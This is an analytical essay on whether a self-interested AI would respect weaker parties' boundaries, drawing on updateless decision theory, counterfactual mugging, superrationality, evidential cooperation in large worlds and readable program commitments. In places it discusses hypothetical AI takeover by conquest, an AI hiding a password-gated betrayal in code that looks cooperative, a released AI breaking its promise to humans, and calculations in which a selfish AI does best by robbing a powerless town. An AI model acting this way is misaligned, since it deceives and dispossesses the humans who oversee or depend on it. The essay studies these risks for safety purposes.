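What people find obvious depends on where they come from. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* who has lived mostly in Paris thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Google's Gemini answered the Eiffel Tower when the commenter asked in English and Notre-Dame when the commenter asked in French.

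Another commenter thinks a civilisation that steals from outsiders would find the question unnatural. It would ask separately about stealing from members and stealing from outsiders, and would expect the first to be bad and the second good. Critch replies that groups are themselves members of a larger group, which can flourish through trade or perish through internal strife, so the argument applies to that larger group too. This works if the groups need each other, but a group that can absorb all the others and do without what they would have produced has little to fear from strife.

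Wei Dai, who also comments on the essay, describes a civilisation like that. Wei Dai routinely shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and reclaims their resources, and those agents do the same to agents below them. Wei Dai imagines a civilisation of countless agents serving one superintelligence, which took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. That civilisation might consider stealing good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or it might never think about stealing at all. Wei Dai concludes that the idea that "stealing is bad" stands out to us partly because we can't make agents that share our goals and put seized resources to full use.

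This is a serious objection to the proposal, because Wei Dai's civilisation closely resembles the dominant party that the rule is supposed to restrain. Critch's definition of stealing also covers less than it seems to, because it excludes stable predation and parasitism, where everyone already expects the taking. If a strong party regularly takes from a weak one and both have come to expect it, the taking may not count as stealing on a literal reading.

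Critch separates recognising a norm from endorsing it and from following it. In some communities Critch has known, everybody would have picked "bad" as the expected answer to a survey question about premarital sex, yet most people were having it. A civilisation that robs its neighbours could likewise know that "stealing is bad" is the common answer and keep stealing. Critch thinks most agents have practical reasons to follow such norms, because it attracts partners and avoids making enemies. Those reasons are weaker for a dominant party, which needs partners less and has less to fear from enemies.

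In the discussion, one commenter suggests that the common answer would permit unlimited exploitation of beings with no power. Critch doubts this, because sentient beings would want a "cosmic insurance contract" in case they became powerless themselves. Critch holds this view less firmly than the one about stealing, and isn't at all confident about how many would honour the contract. The contract also insures against powerlessness in general, and someone with nothing would presumably want a share as well as protected boundaries.

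### Whose holdings count at the start

If a rule protects whatever each party holds when it takes effect, each has a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand. *Providing for Rights*, a paper on Gauthier's theory, similarly argues that earlier predation can make it rational for the victims to accept a social contract that hardly anyone would call just.

One answer is the proviso, the rule in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) against gaining by making others worse off. Gauthier takes it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who required people who claim land to leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier therefore rejects both the economist James Buchanan's view that bargaining starts from whatever results when nobody cooperates and Harsanyi's view that it starts from what the parties can threaten. According to Lehning's *Right Constraints?* (1990), the test compares how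 you fare with how you would have fared in my absence. I may leave you worse off only when I must to avoid becoming worse off myself. Failing to help you doesn't count as making you worse off.

Suppose each network mined 50 units, and the stronger one then took 30 from the weaker. Without the stronger network, the weaker one would still have 50, so the proviso rules out the gain of 30 and the starting point becomes 50/50, the same as equal shares. If the stronger network had instead mined all 80 of its units from ground nobody else was using, the 80/20 split would stand.

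The proviso helps much less when both parties want the same ore. Suppose a single seam holds 100 units and either network alone would have mined all of it. The faster one may end up with 80, leaving the slower one far worse off than it would have been alone. The proviso appears to allow this, because the faster one is also worse off than it would have been alone and could not have left more without losing even more itself. An AI that had diminishing returns from ore and did not know whether it would be fast or slow would prefer a rule that divided the seam.

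A newly started AI may also find no reliable record of how the other network acquired its machines, and both parties can interpret an incomplete record in their own favour. The AI could presume that present holdings are legitimate unless there is clear evidence of seizure, but that would reward whoever best concealed a seizure.

### Secure backyards and unclaimed galaxies

Most of what an advanced AI could use may not belong to anyone yet. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two fears about Clippy, an AI that only wants to make paperclips. One is that it will kill people and take their things, and the other is that it will gain enough power to fill the future with paperclips.

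To distinguish respecting boundaries from sharing equally, Carlsmith imagines a group of people who are unusual only in loving paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and get rich through honest trade. Eventually they control most of the resources within reach and turn them into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure backyard that is very large by today's standards. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but a different sort of wrong from murder or theft. He sees it as more like one country beating another to uninhabited land, and thinks distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense.

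Boundary respect addresses the first fear but does almost nothing about the second. Suppose another 10,000 units lie unclaimed outside both networks' boundaries, and the stronger network gets to them first. It then has 10,080 units to the other's 20 without having crossed a boundary. An AI with square-root utility and even odds of being either network has an expected utility of 52.4 under this arrangement, compared with 50.2 if the stronger network also took the last 20 units and 71.1 if everything were divided equally. This AI therefore gains much less from having its boundaries respected than from sharing the unclaimed units.

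An AI that needs 20 units to survive and has only minor uses for the rest would judge the fence very differently, because the fence would secure almost everything it cares about. Respecting boundaries is therefore more worthwhile for agents whose needs are modest and easily met. Humans are arguably like this, at least compared with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.

The two rules can also be combined, as in liberal societies, which both protect property and tax it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that democratically governed market economies are the best approach even for the far future. Carlsmith asks whether it would be all right to tax rich paperclip makers for the benefit of many poor staple makers, and leaves the question open. A combination looks attractive for an AI choosing in ignorance of its power, with firm protection for bodies, minds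 and a basic stock of resources, and some sharing of any resources beyond that.

### Who has a boundary

Equal shares let an agent get more by copying itself, which is a far bigger problem with software than with people. If one AI split into three, the three would hold 75 of the 100 units, leaving 25 for a neighbour that stayed single. Under boundary respect, the three would have to share what the original had. This seems to be the strongest reason for an AI ignorant of its power to prefer boundaries to equal shares, at least for resources that somebody already holds. Sharing by household or company would reduce the incentive to copy, but the parties would then have to agree on what counted as one household or company.

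Respecting boundaries also raises the question of whose boundaries count. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a set of questions for an AI safety researcher, starts with the boundaries around human beings, then includes plants and animals to some degree, and perhaps nations and institutions. In the discussion of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, one commenter finds it plausible that agents should respect others somewhat weaker than themselves, but wants a better reason to extend this to grass. Critch answers that grass deserves some protection, but very little. Someone else objects that a large enough lawn would then outweigh a person, and Critch suggests that additional grass might matter less and less.

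The veil gives a narrower answer, since a self-interested AI won't turn out to be a lawn or a chicken. Whether it might turn out to be anything like a town of people depends on how it describes the possibilities. The rule it chooses covers the town if it thinks of itself as one of the "agents that could lose everything to a stronger one", but not if it thinks of itself as one of the "automated mining networks". Critch believes that most civilisations would also call it bad to permanently exclude a class such as humans or AIs from cooperation, but a selfish AI would need a reason to care.

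Groups complicate respect for boundaries because their members have boundaries too. Carlsmith notes that people generally accept intrusion into a home to stop child abuse, or into a country to stop genocide, because someone inside is suffering a worse violation. A rule that protected only the outermost boundary would leave those people unprotected from whoever controlled the group.

The strong party may also decide that there is no inner boundary. When Wei Dai raised the example of the coding agents, Critch asked how often Wei Dai intervened. Critch thought that if Wei Dai did so after more than half of the small pieces of text an agent produced, it would be strange to call that agent separate, and more natural to draw the boundary around the whole system. That is reasonable for closely supervised software. But an AI that ran a town's power, water and factories, and overrode most of the town's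 decisions, could apply the same test to the town, so the people it controlled most completely would have the weakest claim to be left alone.

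## What updateless decision theory recommends

Before an AI knows its strength, respecting boundaries may look like its best policy. If it then learns that it is the strong party, following that policy means giving up 20 units. Under most theories of rational choice, an agent should use everything it knows, so an AI that knows it is strong should take the units. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it should follow whichever policy looked best from its prior, even after it has learned which case is actual. Wei Dai, who later raised the coding-agents example against Critch, proposed the theory in 2009. One of the puzzles it was meant to solve had appeared online earlier that year.

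### Paying for a coin that has already landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a thought experiment that *The Hour I First Believed* retells with more dramatic amounts. God, whose predictions are always right, tells you about a fair coin toss. If the coin had come up tails, God would have given you $1,000,000, but only if God predicted that you would hand over $5 on heads. The coin came up heads, and God now asks you for the $5.

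| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$5 | +$1,000,000 | $499,997.50 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays. After it, paying costs $5 and brings nothing, because the million was available only if the coin had landed the other way. Alexander says that most people who hear the puzzle aren't tempted to pay. But someone designing an AI would probably want it to pay, since the designer doesn't know how the coin will land.

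In Nesov's original version, the amounts are $100 and $10,000, and the average gain from paying is $4,950. Nesov rules out precommitment. If you had known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract that cost you $1,000 if you refused. But you hear about it only after the coin has landed, so only your own way of reasoning can commit you to paying. Nesov asks whether someone who pays under these conditions is really winning.

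Agents using either of the two best-known decision theories refuse. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best effects, and under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news. Both agents first take into account that the coin landed heads, so the million plays no part in their calculation. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. They therefore have an incentive to rewrite themselves before such a toss, which is risky for an AI.

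### How the theory chooses

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) treats the AI's decision-making as a computer program. Its input is everything the AI remembers and perceives, and its output is what the AI does. The world is a larger program that runs the AI's program at one or more points. Since the AI doesn't know exactly which world it is in, it keeps a weighted list of possible worlds and assigns a utility to each way they could turn out. It then works out how each world would go under each possible output, and picks the output with the highest weighted total utility.

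In the mugging, the output "pay" costs the AI $5 in the heads case and makes God predict payment in the tails case. The AI does not discard the tails case just because it has seen heads. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that learning how the coin fell makes no difference, because the decision still affects both cases and they still carry equal weight.

A UDT agent still responds to evidence whenever doing so is part of the best policy. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the AI is scored on how accurately it states the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. The best policy is to say one half at first and four ninths after a red ball has been removed, as an ordinary learner would. Unlike other agents, a UDT agent continues to give weight to cases it now knows are not actual.

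In Wei Dai's first version, the AI chose the best output for the particular input it had received. In a revision the following year, it chose its entire policy at once. This matters when responses to different inputs have to be coordinated. Suppose two copies of an AI wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. If each copy reasoned separately, both could choose the same button, but a single policy can assign a different button to each room.

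McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a formula. The expected utility of a policy *f* is

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the AI follows policy *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much the AI values it. Before using any input, the AI calculates the expected value of every possible policy and chooses the policy with the highest. It then takes the action that policy assigns to the input it receives.

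No real AI could check every possible policy, and Wei Dai describes an exhaustive search only for simplicity. A deeper difficulty is that the output of an AI's program is a mathematical fact about the program, so it is unclear how the AI should estimate what would follow from a different output. Wei Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies the answer, and calls how to handle such uncertainty an open problem. Even so, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats the choice of whole policies as an important advance for aligning very capable AI systems with human interests.

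### The 100-unit game as a mugging

In the game with 80 and 20 units, the other party might, when it is strong, spare the AI only if it predicts that the AI would spare it if their positions were reversed. The game is then a counterfactual mugging, and the strong AI is in the position of the person whom God asks for $5. It can keep its side of an arrangement that would have protected it had it been weak, or it can take the 20 units.

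UDT still compares policies by their averages from before the roles were known. An AI with square-root utility and even odds therefore leaves the 20 units alone even when it knows it is strong, while an AI with linear utility has no preference between the two policies.

Paying in the mugging looks like an easier choice than respecting boundaries, because the payment is tiny compared with the prize. A UDT agent that cared only about the expected amount of money would pay the $5 even if tails had only one chance in 100,000, since that chance of a million dollars is worth $10. In the game, the AI gives up 20 units in one case to protect 20 in the other, so taking everything is the better policy if the prior chance of being strong is high enough. An AI that follows UDT would then stick to that policy, because it is the one it would have chosen before knowing its power.

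### From the coin to the moral law

*The Hour I First Believed*, which Alexander wrote for April Fools' Day and Passover in 2018, presents its theology as speculation. Alexander moves from the mugging to morality by imagining a poor person approaching a rich one. The poor person says that God decided which of them would be rich, and claims to have resolved beforehand to give charity if made rich, but only to someone who would have done the same. That did not happen, and the poor person asks whether the rich one will give money anyway.

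Alexander thinks that people who would pay God might also pay here, if they overlook some complications. It isn't clear that the poor person can predict what the rich one would do, or that they made the resolution before finding out that they were poor. The second problem is especially awkward, because a beggar who thinks of the resolution only after becoming poor is asking for payment under an insurance policy that never existed.

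Suppose one superintelligence wants paperclips, another wants thumbtacks, and both agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they could rewrite themselves to pursue a 60/40 mixture of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander calls this a values handshake, and imagines superintelligences in separate universes doing the same by predicting what the others would agree to.

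In a handshake of this kind, weak members would normally get little weight. But each superintelligence could treat its own strength as the result of a coin toss and favour giving the weak more weight, so that it does better if the toss makes it weak. Alexander adds that this might also make the weights easier to calculate. The handshake would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which Alexander identifies with the moral law, at least as utilitarians understand it.

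Giving some extra weight to the weak does not imply equal concern for everybody. A superintelligence with linear utility would gain nothing on average from the extra weight. Even one with diminishing returns would want it only up to the point where the insurance stopped being worthwhile.

Alexander gives separate arguments for why the pact might cover creatures too weak to join it. He suggests that some members would have inherited altruistic values from their makers, that mortals might one day build a superintelligence that joins, and that mortals could become provisional members by doing what the pact's members want. The first argument relies on the members' kindness, and the other two rely on mortals having something to offer. Alexander is also unsure whether we live in a real universe or in a simulation that tests how AIs would behave as partners, and says of this possibility, "I still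 need to think this part through more."

### Insurance for the AI's own goals

Harsanyi's impartial observer takes on other people's preferences, but an agent using UDT keeps its own utility function in every case. If the mining AI wants copper, it still wants copper in the case where it is weak, so its policy protects its copper supply against a stronger party.

Suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong and face a weaker AI, be weak and face a stronger one, or be strong and face a town of people with 20 units. When the other AI is stronger, it spares the first AI only if the first would have spared it. The town never has the power to take anything. With square-root utility, the results are as follows.

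| Policy | Strong against an AI | Weak against an AI | Strong against a town | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take from both | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Spare the AI, take from the town | 8.94 | 4.47 | 10 | 7.81 |
| Spare both | 8.94 | 4.47 | 8.94 | 7.45 |

The AI does best by sparing the other AI and robbing the town. It cares no more about the other AI's goals than about the town's, but the other AI might have been the one with the power to take, while the town could not have been. Sparing the town would benefit the AI only if some stronger party treated the AI better for having such a policy.

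Diminishing returns do not help the town here. They give the AI a stronger reason to protect its own last 20 units, but it values the town's last 20 units only as something it could use. So UDT gives a selfish AI a reason to respect the boundaries of potential partners, but not boundaries in general.

### Not knowing which agent one is

The town would do better if the AI didn't know whether it was the AI or the town. Suppose the AI gave each possibility a one-half chance, and would have the town's goals if it turned out to be the town. It would then make Harsanyi's calculation, and if both parties had square-root utility, the town would keep its 20 units. The AI would also face Harsanyi's problem of comparing utilities, since it would have to decide how much copper matters as much as a person's home.

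An AI can also know which agent it is without knowing its own values. A newly trained system, for example, might not yet know what its training has made it want. It would have reason to keep its options open, but this protects the town only to the extent that the AI thinks its goals may turn out to include the town's welfare. If it put the chance of that at one in a thousand, it would usually give the town's welfare correspondingly little weight.

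A 2022 essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that decision theory gives an AI with alien goals no reason to leave us anything. One commenter on the essay hoped that a fully developed UDT would have an agent reason from such deep ignorance, at a point "all the way back" where it was uncertain which agent it was, but added that the idea might be crazy.

Another commenter replied that this was "way too much updatelessness". An agent would have to adopt this way of reasoning at some point, and by then it would probably know whether its values matched ours, so it would have no incentive to start reasoning as if it didn't. Two agents might both gain if each ignored its own values in this way, but only if their choices were closely linked, and the commenter argued that such agents could cooperate without ignoring their values. The values an agent imagined it might have could also differ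 from those other agents hold.

The first commenter thought the scenario was the most plausible way for UDT to lead to something good for us, but didn't claim it was likely. A third commenter shared the intuition behind it, but saw no reason why an AI would need this more compassionate theory to become powerful. Any hope lay in people working out such a theory and building AIs that used it from the start.

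The objection about incentives seems right. An AI that doesn't know its strength can already want copper, and can see that a certain policy would get it more copper on average. But if an AI that already wants copper is asked to reason as though it might have wanted something else, it will judge that proposal by how much copper it would bring. Reasoning this way would get it less copper unless others would reward it for doing so.

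### Whether paying is a mistake

Many philosophers would already object to paying the $5. Whoever pays after seeing heads knows that paying will make them poorer and gain them nothing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint about functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended each act, including how predictors would have responded.

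In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. FDT says not to pay, because people who don't pay are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the threat has already arrived: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The same objection could be made to a dominant AI that leaves 20 units alone because it might have been weak, since it already knows it isn't.

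Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Defenders of FDT say that its users end up better off, but once the threat has arrived, the person who pays $1 does far better than the one who refuses. A person known to refuse may receive fewer threats over a lifetime, though this depends on how others behave, because someone might set out to punish people who use FDT.

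A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented such a character, No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused to pay. If No-mega's prize is also $1,000,000, paying in Alexander's version is still the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of God is below about one in three. In the boundary game, the equivalent of No-mega would be a league of conquerors that spared only other conquerors. A UDT agent that expected to meet such a league would have a reason to become a conqueror.

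To design a successful agent, Schwarz would instead keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. Under CDT, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail, and someone who cares about a fellow prisoner will not betray them. This answer is attractive for AI safety because an AI that cared about the people in the town would spare them even if it were certain of its own strength, and its designers wouldn't have to worry about predictors or coin tosses. But it doesn't settle what a selfish AI would do, and Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives by following FDT.

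*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to avoid the disagreement by dropping the claim that paying is rational at the time. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance is sometimes useful, so the essay proposes a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, including in situations one never foresaw. Someone who has made this commitment pays because of it, and can admit that they would be better off at that moment if they didn't pay.

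The essay tests this on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one will only cover your home in glitter. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box, and would otherwise have kept the left box empty. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Beforehand, a policy of taking the left box looks excellent, because it almost certainly saves you hours of cleaning. FDT therefore recommends taking the left box even though you can see the bomb. The essay argues that the general commitment covers this case too, but leaves open whether any human could keep it.

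Another of the essay's examples, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is much easier to sympathise with. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict your behaviour will take you to the city only if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't make you pay once you are there, but you are alive because you were the kind of person who would, whereas the person who gives God $5 never receives anything. An AI that others spared while it was weak, because they expected it to show restraint later, would be like the passenger in the city. For an AI that was strong from its first day, leaving the 20 units alone would be much more like paying God.

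## Why the other party's conduct must depend on the policy

Respecting boundaries protects the AI only if a stronger party would treat it worse for having a different policy. A simple inequality shows how strongly that treatment must depend on the AI's policy.

Let *p* be the AI's chance of being strong, *C* what it loses by respecting the other party's boundary when it is strong, and *G* what it gains from being respected when it is weak. The degree of policy dependence, *q*, is the difference between two chances: the chance that a stronger party spares the AI if its policy is to respect boundaries, and the chance that it spares the AI if its policy is to take. Changing from taking to respect costs the AI *pC* on average and brings in (1 − *p*)*qG*, so respect pays ex ante when

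$$(1-p)\,q\,G > p\,C$$

In the square-root version of the 80/20 game, *C* is 1.06 (the difference between 10 and 8.94) and *G* is 4.47, so at even odds *q* must exceed about 0.24. In the linear version, *C* and *G* are both 20, so the AI only breaks even with full dependence (*q* = 1). If a quarter of the seized units went to waste, *C* would fall to 15 and a linear AI would need *q* above 0.75. The threshold also rises with *p*, so an AI that expects to be dominant has less reason to commit.

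*q* measures how much respecting boundaries raises an agent's chance of being spared, so stronger parties can be lenient overall without making respect the better policy. Suppose they spare 90% of the agents that respect boundaries and 70% of those that don't. Then *q* is only 0.2, and the square-root AI does slightly better by taking (6.57 against 6.48), since it would probably be spared anyway. If stronger parties are much harsher, sparing 30% of the agents that respect boundaries and none of the others, *q* is 0.3 and respect is the better policy.

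### Reasoning alike

The other party's conduct could depend on the policy if both parties think in the same way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explored this in 1983 with a game that Caspar Oesterheld retells in simplified form in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Each C answer earns the other 19 people $2 each, and each D answer earns the person who gave it $5. Whatever the others do, a person gets $5 more by answering D. But each person gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

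Hofstadter argued that people who know they reason alike should answer C, because the reasoning that leads one of them to an answer will lead the others to it too. He called this superrationality. Nobody's answer causes anyone else's, any more than one pupil's correct long division causes another's. The answers don't have to be perfectly correlated. If each of the others is more likely by *q* to answer C when one person does, answering C brings in $38 × *q* on average, which is more than $5 once *q* is above 0.13.

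For two parties, Oesterheld's condition is that the recipient's benefit must exceed the helper's loss divided by *q*. If each party has an 80% chance of making the same choice as the other, *q* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit must be more than five thirds of the loss. This condition is the inequality above at even odds.

A difference in power does not by itself weaken this kind of link. Two mining networks that run the same software could have a *q* close to 1 even if one has ten times as many machines. A difference in intelligence matters more, because the more capable system may know arguments the other has never considered. Oesterheld points out that doing something for a particular reason is no evidence of what agents who don't know or care about that reason will do. Someone playing Hofstadter's game against 19 people who mock superrationality would gain nothing by answering C on superrational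 grounds. Likewise, if an AI leaves others alone because of this argument, its choice is no evidence of how a stronger AI that has considered and rejected the argument will act.

Knowing too much about the other party can also break the link between your choice and theirs. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players tells you that 18 of the other 19 will answer D. Your answer is then hardly any evidence about theirs, so you might as well answer D. Everyone else hears a similar prediction and does the same. The players could avoid this by committing to C before they met the postal worker, or by using UDT. Finnveden similarly notes in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that some evidence would predictably lead agents to estimate very small correlations with others.

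There may be no correct value of *q* for an agent to discover. A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay suggests that one AI might see itself as linked to anything that reasons even remotely like it, while another might see itself as linked only to near-perfect copies of its own code. Either view could survive the AI's own scrutiny, as different priors or goals can. If so, an AI's designers might unintentionally determine how much this argument influences it.

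### Helping someone who can't help back

In the 80/20 game, the weak party can't do anything for the strong one. Superrationality can still apply, because the agent that helps you doesn't have to be the one you help. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long list of people who reason alike and don't know their positions on it. Each can either give $5 to the next person on the list or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person above them, but someone who gives has reason to expect that the person above is giving too.

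Oesterheld then imagines the leader of an advanced civilisation that has just met a primitive one. The leader's advisers recommend destroying it and using its resources. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to refuse if the civilisations' decisions are linked strongly enough, since nobody knows which civilisation is the most powerful and the leader's own might meet a stronger one. This argument is very close to the proposal and has the same weakness. If the people on the list knew their places, the first would have nobody above them to receive money from and would keep the $2. The second would foresee this and keep the $2 as well, and so on down the list, unless they had committed beforehand to giving or used UDT.

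Oesterheld also argues that superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate on superrational grounds, because doing so doesn't threaten any of the agents whose help they hope for. Excluding the weak would be riskier, since an agent that does so may itself be weak compared with someone else. An AI could therefore choose to spare only the weaker parties that reason as it does. This would protect the AI as much as sparing all weaker parties would, but it would exclude a town whose people had never heard of superrationality.

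### Deals between unequal parties

Oesterheld doubts that links between people on Earth are usually strong enough to matter. The paper is mainly about a universe so large that it contains vast numbers of similar reasoners who will never meet. If your cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others will cooperate by one percentage point, you can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

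Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, works out when agents in very different situations can make such a deal. Call the benefit an agent can give the other, per unit of its own loss, its leverage. If at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal that both sides expect to gain from exists when

$$c_{AB}\; c_{BA} \times \frac{g_B}{l_A} \times \frac{g_A}{l_B} > 1$$

Here *c*<sub>AB</sub> is how much Alice thinks her joining the deal raises the chance that Bob joins, *c*<sub>BA</sub> is the same for Bob's influence on Alice, and the two fractions are Alice's leverage and Bob's. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can only give Alice money dollar for dollar, and each thinks that joining raises the other's chance of joining by 50 percentage points. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, so a deal can benefit both. If Bob sends Alice $2.33, each of them expects to gain about 17 cents.

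Unequal leverage therefore doesn't rule out a deal as long as the product is large enough. But the weak party in the 80/20 game has no leverage, so the product is zero however alike the two parties are. A strong AI that already knows its position can't gain from this kind of deal with the weak party it faces.

A deal that fails between two agents can become possible in a large universe. Suppose Alice wants paperclips but can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, while Bob wants staples and can make either equally easily. If each has an influence of 10 percentage points on the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, and there is no deal. Now suppose there are huge numbers of Alices and Bobs. When one Alice joins the deal, most of the paperclips lost are those of the other Alices who become more likely to join, not her own. If each Alice has an influence of 20 points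 on other Alices and 10 on Bobs, and each Bob has an influence of 20 points on other Bobs and 10 on Alices, Finnveden's formula divides the 0.06 by 0.2 × 0.2. This gives 1.5, so a deal is possible.

In a large universe, then, the important quantity is the ratio of an agent's influence on those with different goals to its influence on those who share its goals. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. If the ratio were one tenth for both parties, the product of their leverages would have to exceed 100. This matters for boundaries because a stronger party that shared the AI's goals would be much less of a threat.

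*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem between agents who are unsure of each other's values and circumstances. If their actions are independent, the only equilibria are those in which each agent pursues its own values. If their actions are linked, a compromise can be an equilibrium when an agent gains more from others' cooperation than it loses from cooperating itself and from the cooperation of agents like it. Doubting whether the others reason in the right way has the same effect as believing that there are fewer of them.

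Those doubts can greatly reduce the gains from trade. In an example with two types of agent and square-root returns to resources, Treutlein finds that the gains shrink roughly with the square of the probability an agent assigns to meeting the other type. The formula gives a gain of 41% when that probability is one half, about 5% at one quarter, and 0.6% at one tenth. The gains shrink much less with logarithmic returns, which diminish faster.

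Strong parties may also do best by making a deal among themselves. In one of Finnveden's examples, two players each have a button that gives the other $3 but takes $1 from the player who presses it and $1 from a third player. When both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can press a button that costs it $1 and gives $1 to each of the others, but this isn't enough to buy them off. If all three press, their combined gain is only $3, less than the $4 the first two can gain without the third. Two powerful AIs could likewise respect each other's boundaries while ignoring a town's.

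### Prediction by the stronger party

A stronger party could also predict what the AI would have done with power. Relying on such a prediction differs from superrationality in what each side needs to know. *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* notes that in ordinary acausal trade, where agents who can't communicate rely on predicting each other, you usually want to verify that the other agent is cooperating, but in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) you don't.

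The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Soares points out that if you care only about the expected amount of money, you should leave the second box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. The inequality gives the same threshold, because a predictor that is right with probability *a* makes *q* equal to 2*a* − 1, and *q* has to exceed only 0.001 when the gain is $1,000,000 and the cost is $1,000. The 80/20 game requires a more accurate predictor, because the gain is much smaller relative to what the AI gives up. At even odds, an AI with square-root utility needs a stronger party that predicts it correctly about 62% of the time.

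It helps if the stronger party is also more intelligent, because it could presumably run the weaker AI's software in a simulated world where that AI is dominant and watch what it does. This is hard, since an AI might rewrite itself into something quite different before becoming dominant. The stronger party also needs a reason to act on what it finds. Under UDT, it has one if the weaker AI would have made the same check with their positions reversed, when it would have had the extra intelligence to do so.

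A weak party usually can't predict a much more intelligent one, so it can't reliably reward the stronger party for planning to be kind.

### Commitments that others can read

Software agents may be able to show each other their rules directly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another.

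This test is very fragile, since one different character would make both programs defect, and two companies' AIs would be unlikely to pass it. More robust programs cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. An even simpler program cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but each level has a 1% chance of cooperating outright. The chain eventually ends this way, and each level above copies the cooperation.

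A similar program for the 80/20 game would spare a weaker party if that party's program would have spared it. The two programs could differ greatly in size, because only the stronger party needs to read the other's code. But both designers have to submit their programs before they know who is strong. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this approach requires the designers to be rational and does not address how the AI itself should reason or learn.

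Soares describes a hypothetical AI whose code looks cooperative to human readers. A few obscure parts that they can't follow contain a rule to cooperate only with agents capable of finding a certain password ("potato"). The AI would cooperate with an alien superintelligence, which would find the password, but betray the humans. Soares thinks other advanced agents would have little reason to object, because they would pass the test themselves. Readable commitments may therefore protect an AI from more capable agents without protecting anyone who can't read them.

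### Humans who release an AI

Soares's main argument is that an AI using a theory like UDT cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the first box regardless of what you will do, you should take both boxes. If your opponent in a prisoner's dilemma is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, you should defect, because the rock will cooperate anyway.

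Soares allows for an exception. If an AI expects 10% of its opponents to be rocks of this kind, and the other 90% to cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock, then it should cooperate with the rocks too. Defenders of a general norm of boundary respect have to hope for this situation, in which powerful agents care how their partners treat the powerless. Soares doubts that such agents control enough of the universe's wealth to make a difference.

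Suppose some people have built and confined an AI that wants only paperclips, and they can choose whether to release it. They want it to give them half the universe in return. They don't fully understand its mind, but they think there is a 50% chance it will do so. That would be worth a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than what they expect from the next laboratory's AI, so they release it.

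Much later, the AI considers whether to give up half its paperclips. It sees that the people were guessing and would have released it whether or not it was going to do this. Its policy made no difference to their choice, so *q* is zero, and it would gain nothing by giving the paperclips up.

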